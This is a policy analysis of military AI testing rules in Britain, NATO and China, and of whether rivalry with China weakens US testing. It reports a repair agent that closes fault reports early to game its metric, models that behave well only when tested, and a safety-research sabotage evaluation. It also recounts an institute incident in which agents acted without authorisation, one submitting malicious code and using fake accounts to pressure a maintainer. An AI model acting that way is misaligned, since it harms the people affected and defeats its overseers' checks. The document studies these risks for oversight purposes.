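The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the closest British counterpart to Directive 3000.09, but it covers much more than weapons. Its examples include object recognition, logistics planning, software that proposes courses of action, and language models used in personnel work. It would therefore apply to the squadron's repair agent, which the American directive leaves out, and to software that recommends targets, which the directive does not clearly cover. Common office tools such as Microsoft's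 Copilot are exempt when the risk is low.

In these rules, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks advice.

| Rule | Force | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the AI across all its intended conditions, including realistic edge cases | Must | A drone meant for Norway has to work in snow |
| Show that it behaves safely outside those conditions | Must | In unexpected fog, the drone holds its fire |
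| After an update, test old behaviours as well as new ones | Must | A better tank detector can still recognise a lorry |
| Keep training, test and verification data separate | Must | Checkers use pictures that the developers did not train on |
| Monitor performance during use | Must | Someone notices when false alarms rise |
| Justify the measure used to optimise the system | Should | Developers explain why they reward the repair agent for aircraft listed as ready |
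| Give evidence that the testing was sufficient | Should | The team reports which conditions it never tried |
| Have independent ethics assurance on large or risky projects | Should | Someone outside the team reviews its judgement |

Most of the duties concern accidents. The ministry doesn't mention misalignment by name, but one duty would help to find it. Where a system learns its behaviour from data, developers must show that the training method and data meet the "intent" of the requirement. The repair agent meets the wording of its requirement but not the intent. The rule on justifying the measure addresses this fault most directly, but it is only advice. The ministry doesn't tell testers to check whether a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and neither does the American directive.

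The ministry sets no general maximum error rate and asks for confidence "commensurate with the risk". It does suggest that AI should be no riskier than the people or software it replaces. If human analysts mistake two lorries in a hundred for missile launchers, testers could compare the software's error rate with that. The American directive, which refers to "acceptable levels", gives no such benchmark.

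### Who can set a British rule aside

When a system can't meet a rule, the ministry allows "tailoring", a departure from that rule. The project must assess and manage the extra risk, but the rules don't set a time limit, require a public record or name an official who must approve the departure itself.

A project's overall risk rating determines who approves it. Projects rated critical or severe go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Those rated major go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee, while those rated moderate or minor stay within the service or agency concerned.

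This rating depends on *residual risk*, the danger that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose an armed drone would be rated "severe" without an operator but "moderate" with one who can stop it. The air force could then approve it internally, even though an enemy could remove that safeguard by jamming the radio link. The ministry singles out AI that causes physical effects for "special attention", but does not make clear whether all such projects must go to the central AI policy unit or only the riskiest.

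The British rules are firmer about stopping AI. Officials must halt development or deployment when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. They must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it, and reject AI where they cannot check it well enough for the job. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has the opposite task of finding requirements that hinder its use.

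These rules are ministry policy, however. Unlike Congress, Parliament has not required operational testing by law, so officials could weaken the rules without a vote. The cover note describes them as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still unfinished, and teams that can't yet comply are asked to plan how they will.

### How far Britain has carried out its rules

By late 2025, each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This isn't directly comparable with the Pentagon's three filled posts out of ten, because the British role can go to someone who already has another senior job. A full set of appointments could therefore add very few working hours.

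The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a remark that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance. No published figure shows whether budgets did allow for them. The risk assessment toolkit that goes with the rules is not available to the public either, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams developing military AI.

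The boards of the main defence organisations must also send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of AI assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Several years of these statements would reveal more than any strategy, but the rules don't require the ministry to publish them. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the senior officers' work, links good governance to the Strategic Defence Review's aim of readiness for war.

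Britain has a stronger tradition of studying failures in aviation. The ministry's Defence Safety Authority convenes inquiries into serious accidents, and the ministry has published reports on several crashes of the army's Watchkeeper drone. The AI rules don't create an equivalent for software failures that cause no physical accident. They do require information about known errors and weaknesses to accompany a model, so a second squadron considering the repair agent should learn about the closed fault reports if the first squadron noticed them.

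### What changed when "Safety" became "Security"

The AI Security Institute does Britain's best-known work on misalignment. It is part of the technology department, not the Ministry of Defence, and was called the AI Safety Institute until Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025.

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse and told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Those changes give more weight to dangers from hostile users. But Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and in his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented the new name as a better description of priorities the institute had always had.

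In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw a turn towards the use of advanced AI in defence and national security, citing the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle's letter describes a narrower partnership, closer to studying a threat than to fielding a weapon. The two bodies were to "continue" working together, and their joint task was to assess what advanced models could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses.

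The institute has continued to study misalignment since its name changed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that it was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control, and how prone models are to "misaligned actions". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do some of the work. These results need caution because testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is harder than testing what it can do, and the institute described such tests as "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

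The AI Security Institute also runs a fund for outside researchers. The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. For the repair agent, the first would mean locking the fault reports, and the second would mean training it not to close them early. This wording frames misalignment as a security problem, which may help research on it get funding from a government preparing for war.

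### What Britain spends on the institute

The government's 2025 spending review gave the institute, which studies misalignment, £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026, Healey, who had earlier asked for a more lethal army and was now Chancellor, added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money would support testing, research and technical standards.

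The same package included £165 million for biological threats, £60 million for a national cyber shield and £70 million for a centre to find software weaknesses. These total £295 million, about two and a half times the institute's new money, and mostly concern attackers and disease. Support for British AI is larger still. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in AI companies and hardware. The institute's funding in the two announcements totals £360 million, but the sums may cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

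Neither funding announcement for the institute separates money for misalignment from money for work on hackers or weapons. The research fund is easier to identify, but its total of more than £27 million overstates what Britain pays, because the AI Security Institute lists Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among the backers. The fund is closed to applications, and *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

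### A failure in the institute's own laboratory

On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had given AI agents a hacking challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published their account a week later.

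Ten in 122 is about 8%, but that rate comes from one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions, so it is weak evidence of how an agent scheduling repairs would behave. In the worst case, which is more informative, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

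The AI Security Institute first treated the event as a security breach and improved its monitoring and barriers. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published in October 2026, then examined why the model had acted outside its limits.

By the four tests for failure analysis, this is a good record with one weakness, which is that the institute investigated itself. Outsiders can read the results, and other laboratories can learn from them. Anthropic did a separate analysis, but as the model's developer it also had an interest in the outcome. The public record contains nothing this detailed about a misaligned AI system in the British armed forces, though such a failure could have happened without being made public.

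### NATO's principles and its members' tests

NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, its main statement of purpose, names Russia as the most direct threat and says China seeks to control key technologies. The alliance's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, also covers dangers from its members' own AI systems. It sets six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

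NATO's reliability principle calls for testing a system within a defined use throughout its life. Its governability principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The governability principle would cover the repair agent, although NATO may have had ordinary malfunctions in mind.

Members have committed to these principles, but NATO has no inspector who can stop Britain from using a drone that breaks them. Testing may follow NATO or national procedures, and a NATO technical standard takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it. The principles therefore matter most where a member turns them into its own rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence described its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and British officials must follow the ministry's version.

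NATO has tried to go further. In early 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish that year. In November 2024, the British rules still described the standard as under development. Even when finished, it could stop a purchase only if members required it.

The 2024 revision also called for an alliance-wide testing system that would draw on centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for technology start-ups. These centres can give small companies access to laboratories and test ranges they couldn't otherwise afford. NATO members share the centres but don't have to send their weapons there. Most of the money for military tests stays in national budgets and doesn't appear in NATO's accounts.

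NATO has more control over what it buys for itself. In 2025, it acquired a version of the Maven targeting system for its own military headquarters. NATO announced that the purchase had taken only six months, among the fastest in its history, but it did not publish a comparable account of test results. That summer, its leaders agreed to aim to adopt new technologies within 24 months. Like Hegseth's 30-day target for commercial models, this target measures speed, though it is much looser, partly because it covers hardware.

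### What China publishes about AI risk

Chinese official documents also strongly emphasise competition with rival states. The 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority and predicted "intelligent warfare", in which AI is central. In 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

China's diplomats have also warned about military AI. In a 2021 position paper at the United Nations, they urged countries to keep weapons under human control, improve the reliability of AI and avoid seeking absolute military advantage through it. Because the paper was meant for foreign governments, it may be as much an attempt to restrain a stronger rival as a description of Chinese practice. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, Britain endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, but China and the United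 States declined to.

Chinese civilian documents are more explicit about loss of control than the American threat assessments are. The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in 2024, lists the risk that AI could acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In April of that year, Xi had told the Communist Party's leadership that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

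The framework is guidance, and its existence doesn't show that anyone tests Chinese weapons for these dangers. China has binding checks on chatbots offered to the public, but they focus heavily on politically sensitive and illegal content. A model could pass them and still pursue the wrong goal in a military system.

### What outsiders infer about testing in the Chinese army

A binding regulation on how China's army tests equipment took effect in February 2022. According to the official summary, it covers performance tests, operational trials and assessment after a weapon enters service. The authorities did not publish the full text, so outsiders can't see how it treats a software update, who may grant a waiver, or whether the army applies special tests to AI.

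Military writing gives some indirect evidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found Chinese specialists worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust. This shows that they recognise accident risk, but not that programme managers test more because of it. Specialists who describe a technical weakness may also be asking for research money.

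China's spending figures reveal even less. Its defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion, with no equivalent of a line for DOT&E. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from the same Georgetown centre, used public purchasing notices from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is now old, leaves out secret contracts and doesn't separate testing from development, so it can't be used to work out whether China's testing effort is growing or shrinking.

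### The three compared

In the table, "documented" means that officials or a named report have published the fact, "inferred" means that it follows from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means that public sources don't show whether it is true.

| Question | Britain | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rivals do officials name? | Documented: Russia and China | Documented: Russia and China | Documented: the United States |
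| Do they name accidents? | Documented: in military rules | Documented: in its principles | Documented: in diplomatic papers |
| Do they name misalignment? | Documented: by the civilian institute | Inferred: "unintended behaviour" would cover it | Documented: in civilian guidance |
| Which military AI tests are binding? | Documented: ministry rules, not statute | Documented: members apply their own procedures | Unknown: only general weapons rules are public |
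| Who can waive them? | Documented in part: projects may tailor rules | Inferred: each member decides | Unknown |
| How much goes to testing military AI? | Unknown: only the civilian institute has a public figure | Inferred: most of it is in national budgets | Unknown |
| Who does the work? | Documented: senior officers in post; number of testers unknown | Inferred: mostly members' own staff | Unknown |
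| Are failures studied in public? | Documented: at the civilian institute and for some drone crashes | Inferred: left mainly to members | Unknown for military AI |

Britain comes closest to combining a strong focus on rival states with strong safety checks on its own AI. Its ministers talk of readiness for war with a nuclear power, while its rules require testing of far more military AI than Directive 3000.09 covers. Its civilian institute has received more money and has publicly reported a failure of its own. This suggests that a government preoccupied with rivals won't necessarily neglect the dangers of its own AI.

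The institute's work is weaker evidence about the armed forces. It mainly tests other organisations' models, many of them American, so a bad result doesn't delay a British weapon or have consequences for a British general. The Ministry of Defence has to decide whether to delay its own weapons when they test badly, but its spending on AI tests isn't public. That spending could be growing with the autonomous systems budget or falling behind it, and either would be consistent with the published rules.

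NATO also addresses rivals and assurance together, but it leaves the hard choices to its members. China's civilian guidance treats loss of control as a serious risk, but the evidence that would show whether its army does the same is secret, so China can't currently be used as evidence for or against the crowding-out claim.

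## How to test whether rivalry is the cause

The United States has a sharp rivalry with China and has made a large cut to an independent testing office, and it publishes enough about each for outsiders to look for a link. The timing could still be a coincidence. To judge whether it is, an outsider needs to know how rivalry could lower safety and whether the American record fits that mechanism better than it fits other explanations.

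### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

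The race has three parameters: the number of teams, *n*; the maximum capability, *µ*; and enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

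Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1, neither knows who is ahead, and both start with total safety, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and each extra win is worth *e* to it. But the cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut if *e* = 1, when the gain is 0.01, but not if *e* = 0.4, when the gain is only 0.004.

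When a cut benefits one team, it benefits the other too. Both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that fraction is 1 or more, neither team cuts.

| Race | *n* | *µ* | *e* | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two less hostile rivals | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Two mild rivals | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
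| Two bitter rivals, but skill matters more | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five bitter rivals | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Rivalry therefore lowers safety in this model only when losing is painful enough and cutting corners helps enough.

When the teams can see each other's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Below that level, the other team can't gain by being more reckless. Between bitter rivals, a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one ahead by 0.3 chooses 0.3. On average across all possible leads, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster for two bitter rivals from a half to two-thirds.

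Later models qualify this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but cut safety drastically when they learn that it is narrow. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains endless racing but high risk rules it out. If the same holds for armies, a race would weaken precautions against ordinary accidents sooner than those against a catastrophe that both sides fear.

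There is some evidence that people take more risks after a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' general taste for risk significantly affected how often they chose Unsafe, although the researchers had predicted both effects. They then looked for other patterns and found that, in their two fullest statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were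 ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of those models.

Testing the crowding-out claim requires comparing how often people choose Unsafe with and without a rival. The experiment doesn't allow that comparison, because every pair in it was in a race.

### Objections to the race picture

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) pointed out that the usual definitions of an arms race require abnormal growth in military spending. One definition requires growth above 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon's AI research cost $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the budget and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by the organisation that learns to use the technology. His argument about spending has since weakened. The fiscal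 2027 request for autonomous warfare alone is about eleven times the 2020 estimate, though Congress hasn't approved it and much of it would pay for hardware.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a race needs a finish line, which military AI lacks, and that a leader's progress tends to help its competitors advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads, such as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades.

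In the terms of the 2013 model, Arbel and Tokson argue that enmity, *e*, is lower than officials think. If a lead is brief, losing it does little harm, and nobody should give up much safety to keep it. But a short lead could still decide a war that started during it. Officials also act on the enmity they believe exists. Arbel and Tokson worry about this too, since they think talk of a race can create one.

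None of these critics concludes that testing is secure. Scharre warned that the mere perception of a race could lead militaries to field unsafe systems. Abiri (2025) argued in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments that dismantle oversight to get ahead of China or the United States endanger everyone, including themselves. An outsider can therefore test whether rivalry reduces safety work without first deciding whether "race" is the right word.

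### How rivalry can pay for testing

In the 2013 model, a precaution always lowers a team's score, which is a strong assumption for a weapon. A drone that confuses tanks with lorries wastes its missiles, and an enemy who learns of the fault will use lorries as decoys. Finding and fixing the fault makes the drone safer and more useful.

Suppose the formula also counts the performance gained from testing, and this gain makes up for half the lost speed. Cutting safety by 0.01 then raises the chance of winning by only 0.005. With two bitter rivals and *µ* = 1, the gain from cutting at full safety just equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to cut. If the performance gain is greater than the lost speed, cutting testing never helps a team win.

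The Pentagon used this argument to justify its Responsible AI programme. CDAO opened its description of the programme's toolkit with a passage in which Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, called for an approach that "not only enhances our military capabilities, but also builds confidence with end-users". Commanders don't use systems they don't trust. Scharre made the same point about armies in general, and noted that military equipment is often tougher than its commercial equivalent because designers expect it to face heat, shocks and enemies. The National Security Commission on AI treated testing as an American advantage because it expected Russia and China to field systems that had been tested less.

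In a recent case at the National Security Agency (NSA), rivalry protected a kind of security testing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reported that the agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and kept doing so after Hegseth banned Anthropic's products. The agency was also testing Mythos against foreign networks. A former senior official said that ending its use of the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

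Rivalry probably makes agencies much more willing to fund some tests than others. Officials who fear Chinese hackers will look for security holes, and officials who expect jamming will test radio links. They have less reason to test whether a repair agent closes fault reports early, because that behavior gives a rival nothing obvious to attack. According to ChinaTechNews, the administration told leading AI companies in August 2026 that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to build biological weapons or break into classified systems. Neither check would detect a repair agent that closes fault reports early.

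### Timing

If rivalry crowds out safety work, testing and assurance should have shrunk as the rivalry sharpened. From 2018 to 2024 they mostly grew. The Pentagon called China's conduct destabilising in its 2018 strategy, and in 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, warned of a "digital arms race with China". In the same years the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI (2020), ordered a framework for testing AI (2021), signed the 64-part Responsible AI plan (2022) and issued its first manual on operational testing of AI systems (2024). The budget account of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2024.

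Some of this growth was only on paper, and it started from a low base. Scharre quotes a 2019 RAND study that found the Pentagon's test processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the claim, that talk of a Chinese threat is enough to shrink safety work.

Rivalry could still be the cause if what matters is how close the race is. In the 2013 model, a leader cuts safety when its lead narrows. DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared in January 2025, four months before Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink, and ChinaTechNews reported that people in the administration now fear losing a lead of roughly six months. But Trump returned to office the same month DeepSeek released its model, so the timing of the 2025 cuts fits either a narrower lead or a new president.

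The next few years could show which explanation is better. The closeness of the race would look like the better one if the American lead widened again under the same president and testing recovered, but not if the lead widened and the cuts continued.

### Stated reasons

Hegseth mentioned speed but not China when he explained the May 2025 cuts to DOT&E, at least in the passages that Military Times published. He wrote that some of the office's functions did "not support operational agility or resource efficiency" and presented the change as part of an "America First" defence strategy. A wish to deploy weapons faster could come from worry about China, impatience with a slow bureaucracy, or both.

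The link is much plainer in his January 2026 AI strategy. In it, the Department of War treats testing as a blocker, concludes that "speed wins" in the military AI race, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the country paused development to work on safety. When the Pentagon took down its public test reports in July 2026, it cited what adversaries could do with AI.

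So the claim passes this test for the AI strategy and the missing reports but fails it for the staff cut, which weakened independent testing more than the other two did.

The reasons officials give can overstate or understate the role of rivalry. An official who dislikes testers can cite China because few people in Washington will argue, and one who is worried about China may avoid naming it before a summit. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, suspects the first. She argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so a claim about the race works as an order that officials can't question. If the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board published its decisions, one way to check would be to compare the tests it waives. If it waived tests of payroll software as readily as tests of anti-drone systems, fear of China would be a poor explanation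 for the waivers.

### Substitution

The fiscal 2027 request can be used to check directly whether the Pentagon needed the testers' money for something else. It cuts DOT&E by $223.8 million and adds $133.3 billion to RDT&E.

$223.8 million ÷ $133.3 billion = 0.17%

The money taken from DOT&E would therefore cover about $1 in every $600 of the increase. Congress may never provide the reconciliation money. Without it, RDT&E would rise by only about $8.4 billion, and the cut would still equal less than 3% of the rise.

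A shortage of money didn't force this cut, which rules out the version of crowding out in which weapons and testers compete for the same dollars. The requested growth in central accounts for test equipment is also evidence against it.

Rivalry could still have led to the cut by changing the Secretary's priorities. A Secretary who thinks each month matters may value DOT&E less because its findings can delay a programme, so cutting the office could save time even if it saves almost no money. The calculation doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't support it either, since a Secretary who simply disliked outside scrutiny would have made the same cut.

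Skilled people are scarcer than money, so substitution is more plausible for staff than for funding. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use special hiring and pay powers to bring technical staff into AI roles faster, and gave each part of the department 60 days to submit a hiring plan. A month later, most posts in the Responsible AI division were still vacant. An engineer who can test a targeting model can usually help to build one, so a hiring drive for builders could draw people away from testing without anyone intending it. To show that this happened, researchers would need to know where departing testers went and which vacancies received the special pay. The hiring plans, if the Pentagon released them, would show which vacancies received it.

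### Comparison with other states and other periods

If rivalry alone were enough to displace safety work, it should do so wherever governments feel threatened. Britain is preparing for war but also has broad testing rules, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because British spending on military AI tests isn't public and a race for technical leadership may affect testing differently from preparation for a land war.

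The Pentagon's V-22 Osprey programme is also a useful comparison, because it cut testing short when no rival was about to field a better tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. In April 2000, eight years after the Soviet Union ended, an Osprey crashed and killed 19 American servicemembers. Scharre recounts that the programme had planned 103 tests of the airflow problem that caused the crash but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

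The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from conception to operational use, so a programme can rush a test and still be slow overall. Any study that blames rivalry for a missing AI test should therefore include a count of the tests that similar programmes skipped before anyone worried about Chinese AI.

### Other explanations for the cuts

At least four other causes could have weakened testing since 2025. Each of them, like rivalry, fits some of the record.

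| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost cutting | The $300 million savings estimate, and the role of the government's cost-cutting team | A request for 63% more research money |
| Faster purchasing | Complaints about delay, and shortcuts in programmes as old as the V-22 | The removal of old test reports from a public website |
| Distrust of oversight offices | Less money for DOT&E alongside more for test equipment | The long gap in Responsible AI meetings that began in late 2024 |
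| Party politics | The repeal of Biden's memorandum on AI | The AI principles of Trump's first term, and the Republican senator who objected to the DOT&E cuts |
| Rivalry with China | The 30-day target for new models | Seven years of growing safety work during the same rivalry |

Distrust of oversight fits the budget request best. An administration that wanted weapons tested but didn't want an independent office to publish the results would fund ranges and instruments while shrinking DOT&E, which is roughly what this one requested. But the evidence for this motive is indirect, and would be stronger if the administration had also made similarly deep cuts to auditors and inspectors whose work doesn't involve foreign rivals.

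The wording of the January strategy reflects party politics. Hegseth put his instructions on Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and attacked diversity policies in the same paragraph. Officials who associate AI safety with the other party's social programme may cut it for that reason, whether or not they are worried about China. The association isn't inevitable, since the Pentagon adopted its AI principles during Trump's first term.

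These causes can also combine. Distrust may determine which office loses staff, while the rivalry provides an argument for the cuts that Congress finds hard to resist. Rivalry would then matter without being the original motive, and removing it might make the cuts harder to defend without preventing them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a fifth possible explanation, because it changed which models the military could use and who could set limits on them. Singh writes that CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that the company's Claude model ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

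Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline of the dispute from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. According to Singh, Trump had already told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

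Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memo: Anthropic had refused the contract term, it could alter the model's safeguards and internal settings, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this last episode raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding and said the company had no remote "kill switch".

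The courts have split, partly because two different laws are involved. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier can do to a product. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a company that openly enforces its terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed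 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute has had mixed effects on testers. Trump's order, taken literally, would stop agencies from running Claude even to evaluate it, but officials didn't apply it everywhere, since the NSA used Mythos. ChinaTechNews reported that in mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1, then within a month told them to ignore the instruction for the time being. A contractor that replaces the language model in targeting software can't rely on the old test results, so each reversal could create or cancel a round of testing.

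The workload also grew, because the Pentagon went from one supplier to eight on its most secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry note that this increase followed the dispute. A Pentagon official told ChinaTechNews that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The 40 analysts who could check 8,000 answers in ten working days could check 3,200 in four. If they found no serious errors, they could be about 95 percent confident only that the true rate of serious errors was below roughly one in 1,070. Google may have given the Pentagon earlier access, which would have allowed more checks.

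Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company that believes its model is too unreliable to select targets can still tell the Pentagon and share its test results, but it will find it harder to put a limit on that use in a contract. The Pentagon's own testers then judge the model's reliability, and the independent office that oversees them is much smaller than it was before May 2025.

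The dispute is hard to explain if the race with China drives everything. A Secretary who cared only about staying ahead would have had good reason to keep one of the best American models on the Pentagon's networks. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing one of the world's leading AI companies. Hegseth ranked control over suppliers above access to that model, at least for most uses. But officials at the NSA, where the fear of foreign hackers was most direct, kept the model and continued testing with it.

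### When a close rival justifies more accident risk

A commander may be right to skip a test, although the discussion so far has treated skipped tests as a harm. Militaries accept accidents as part of preparing for war. Scharre notes that more than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. An army that tried to prevent every avoidable accident would hardly train, and it would lose more people when it had to fight.

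Suppose a navy has new software that helps a ship shoot down a rival's attack drones, but the software still has three months of trials left. Skipping the trials would raise the chance of an accident that kills five sailors from 1% to 5%, which adds 0.2 expected deaths. Waiting would expose the ship to an attack that would kill 100 people and that the software would have stopped. The two risks are equal if the chance of such an attack during the three months is 0.2%. If the rival is far behind and the chance is 0.05%, the navy should finish the trials. If the rival is close and the chance is 1%, skipping them saves 0.8 expected lives.

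This is the best argument for Hegseth's view that slowness carries its own risk, and it holds even if everyone is careful. But it depends on numbers, and for a new system the most important ones are unknown until somebody tests it. The V-22's managers didn't know how dangerous the aircraft was, so they didn't choose to trade 19 lives for an earlier delivery. An untested system may also fail at its main job. If the ship's software stopped only half of the attacks, the break-even chance would double to 0.4%.

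The argument is strongest for a defensive system that troops need now, that a sailor can switch off, and whose accidents would stay small. It is weak for a drone whose mistake could start the war it was meant to deter. It hardly applies to the repair agent, because a squadron gains no advantage over China when its commander overestimates how many of its aircraft work.

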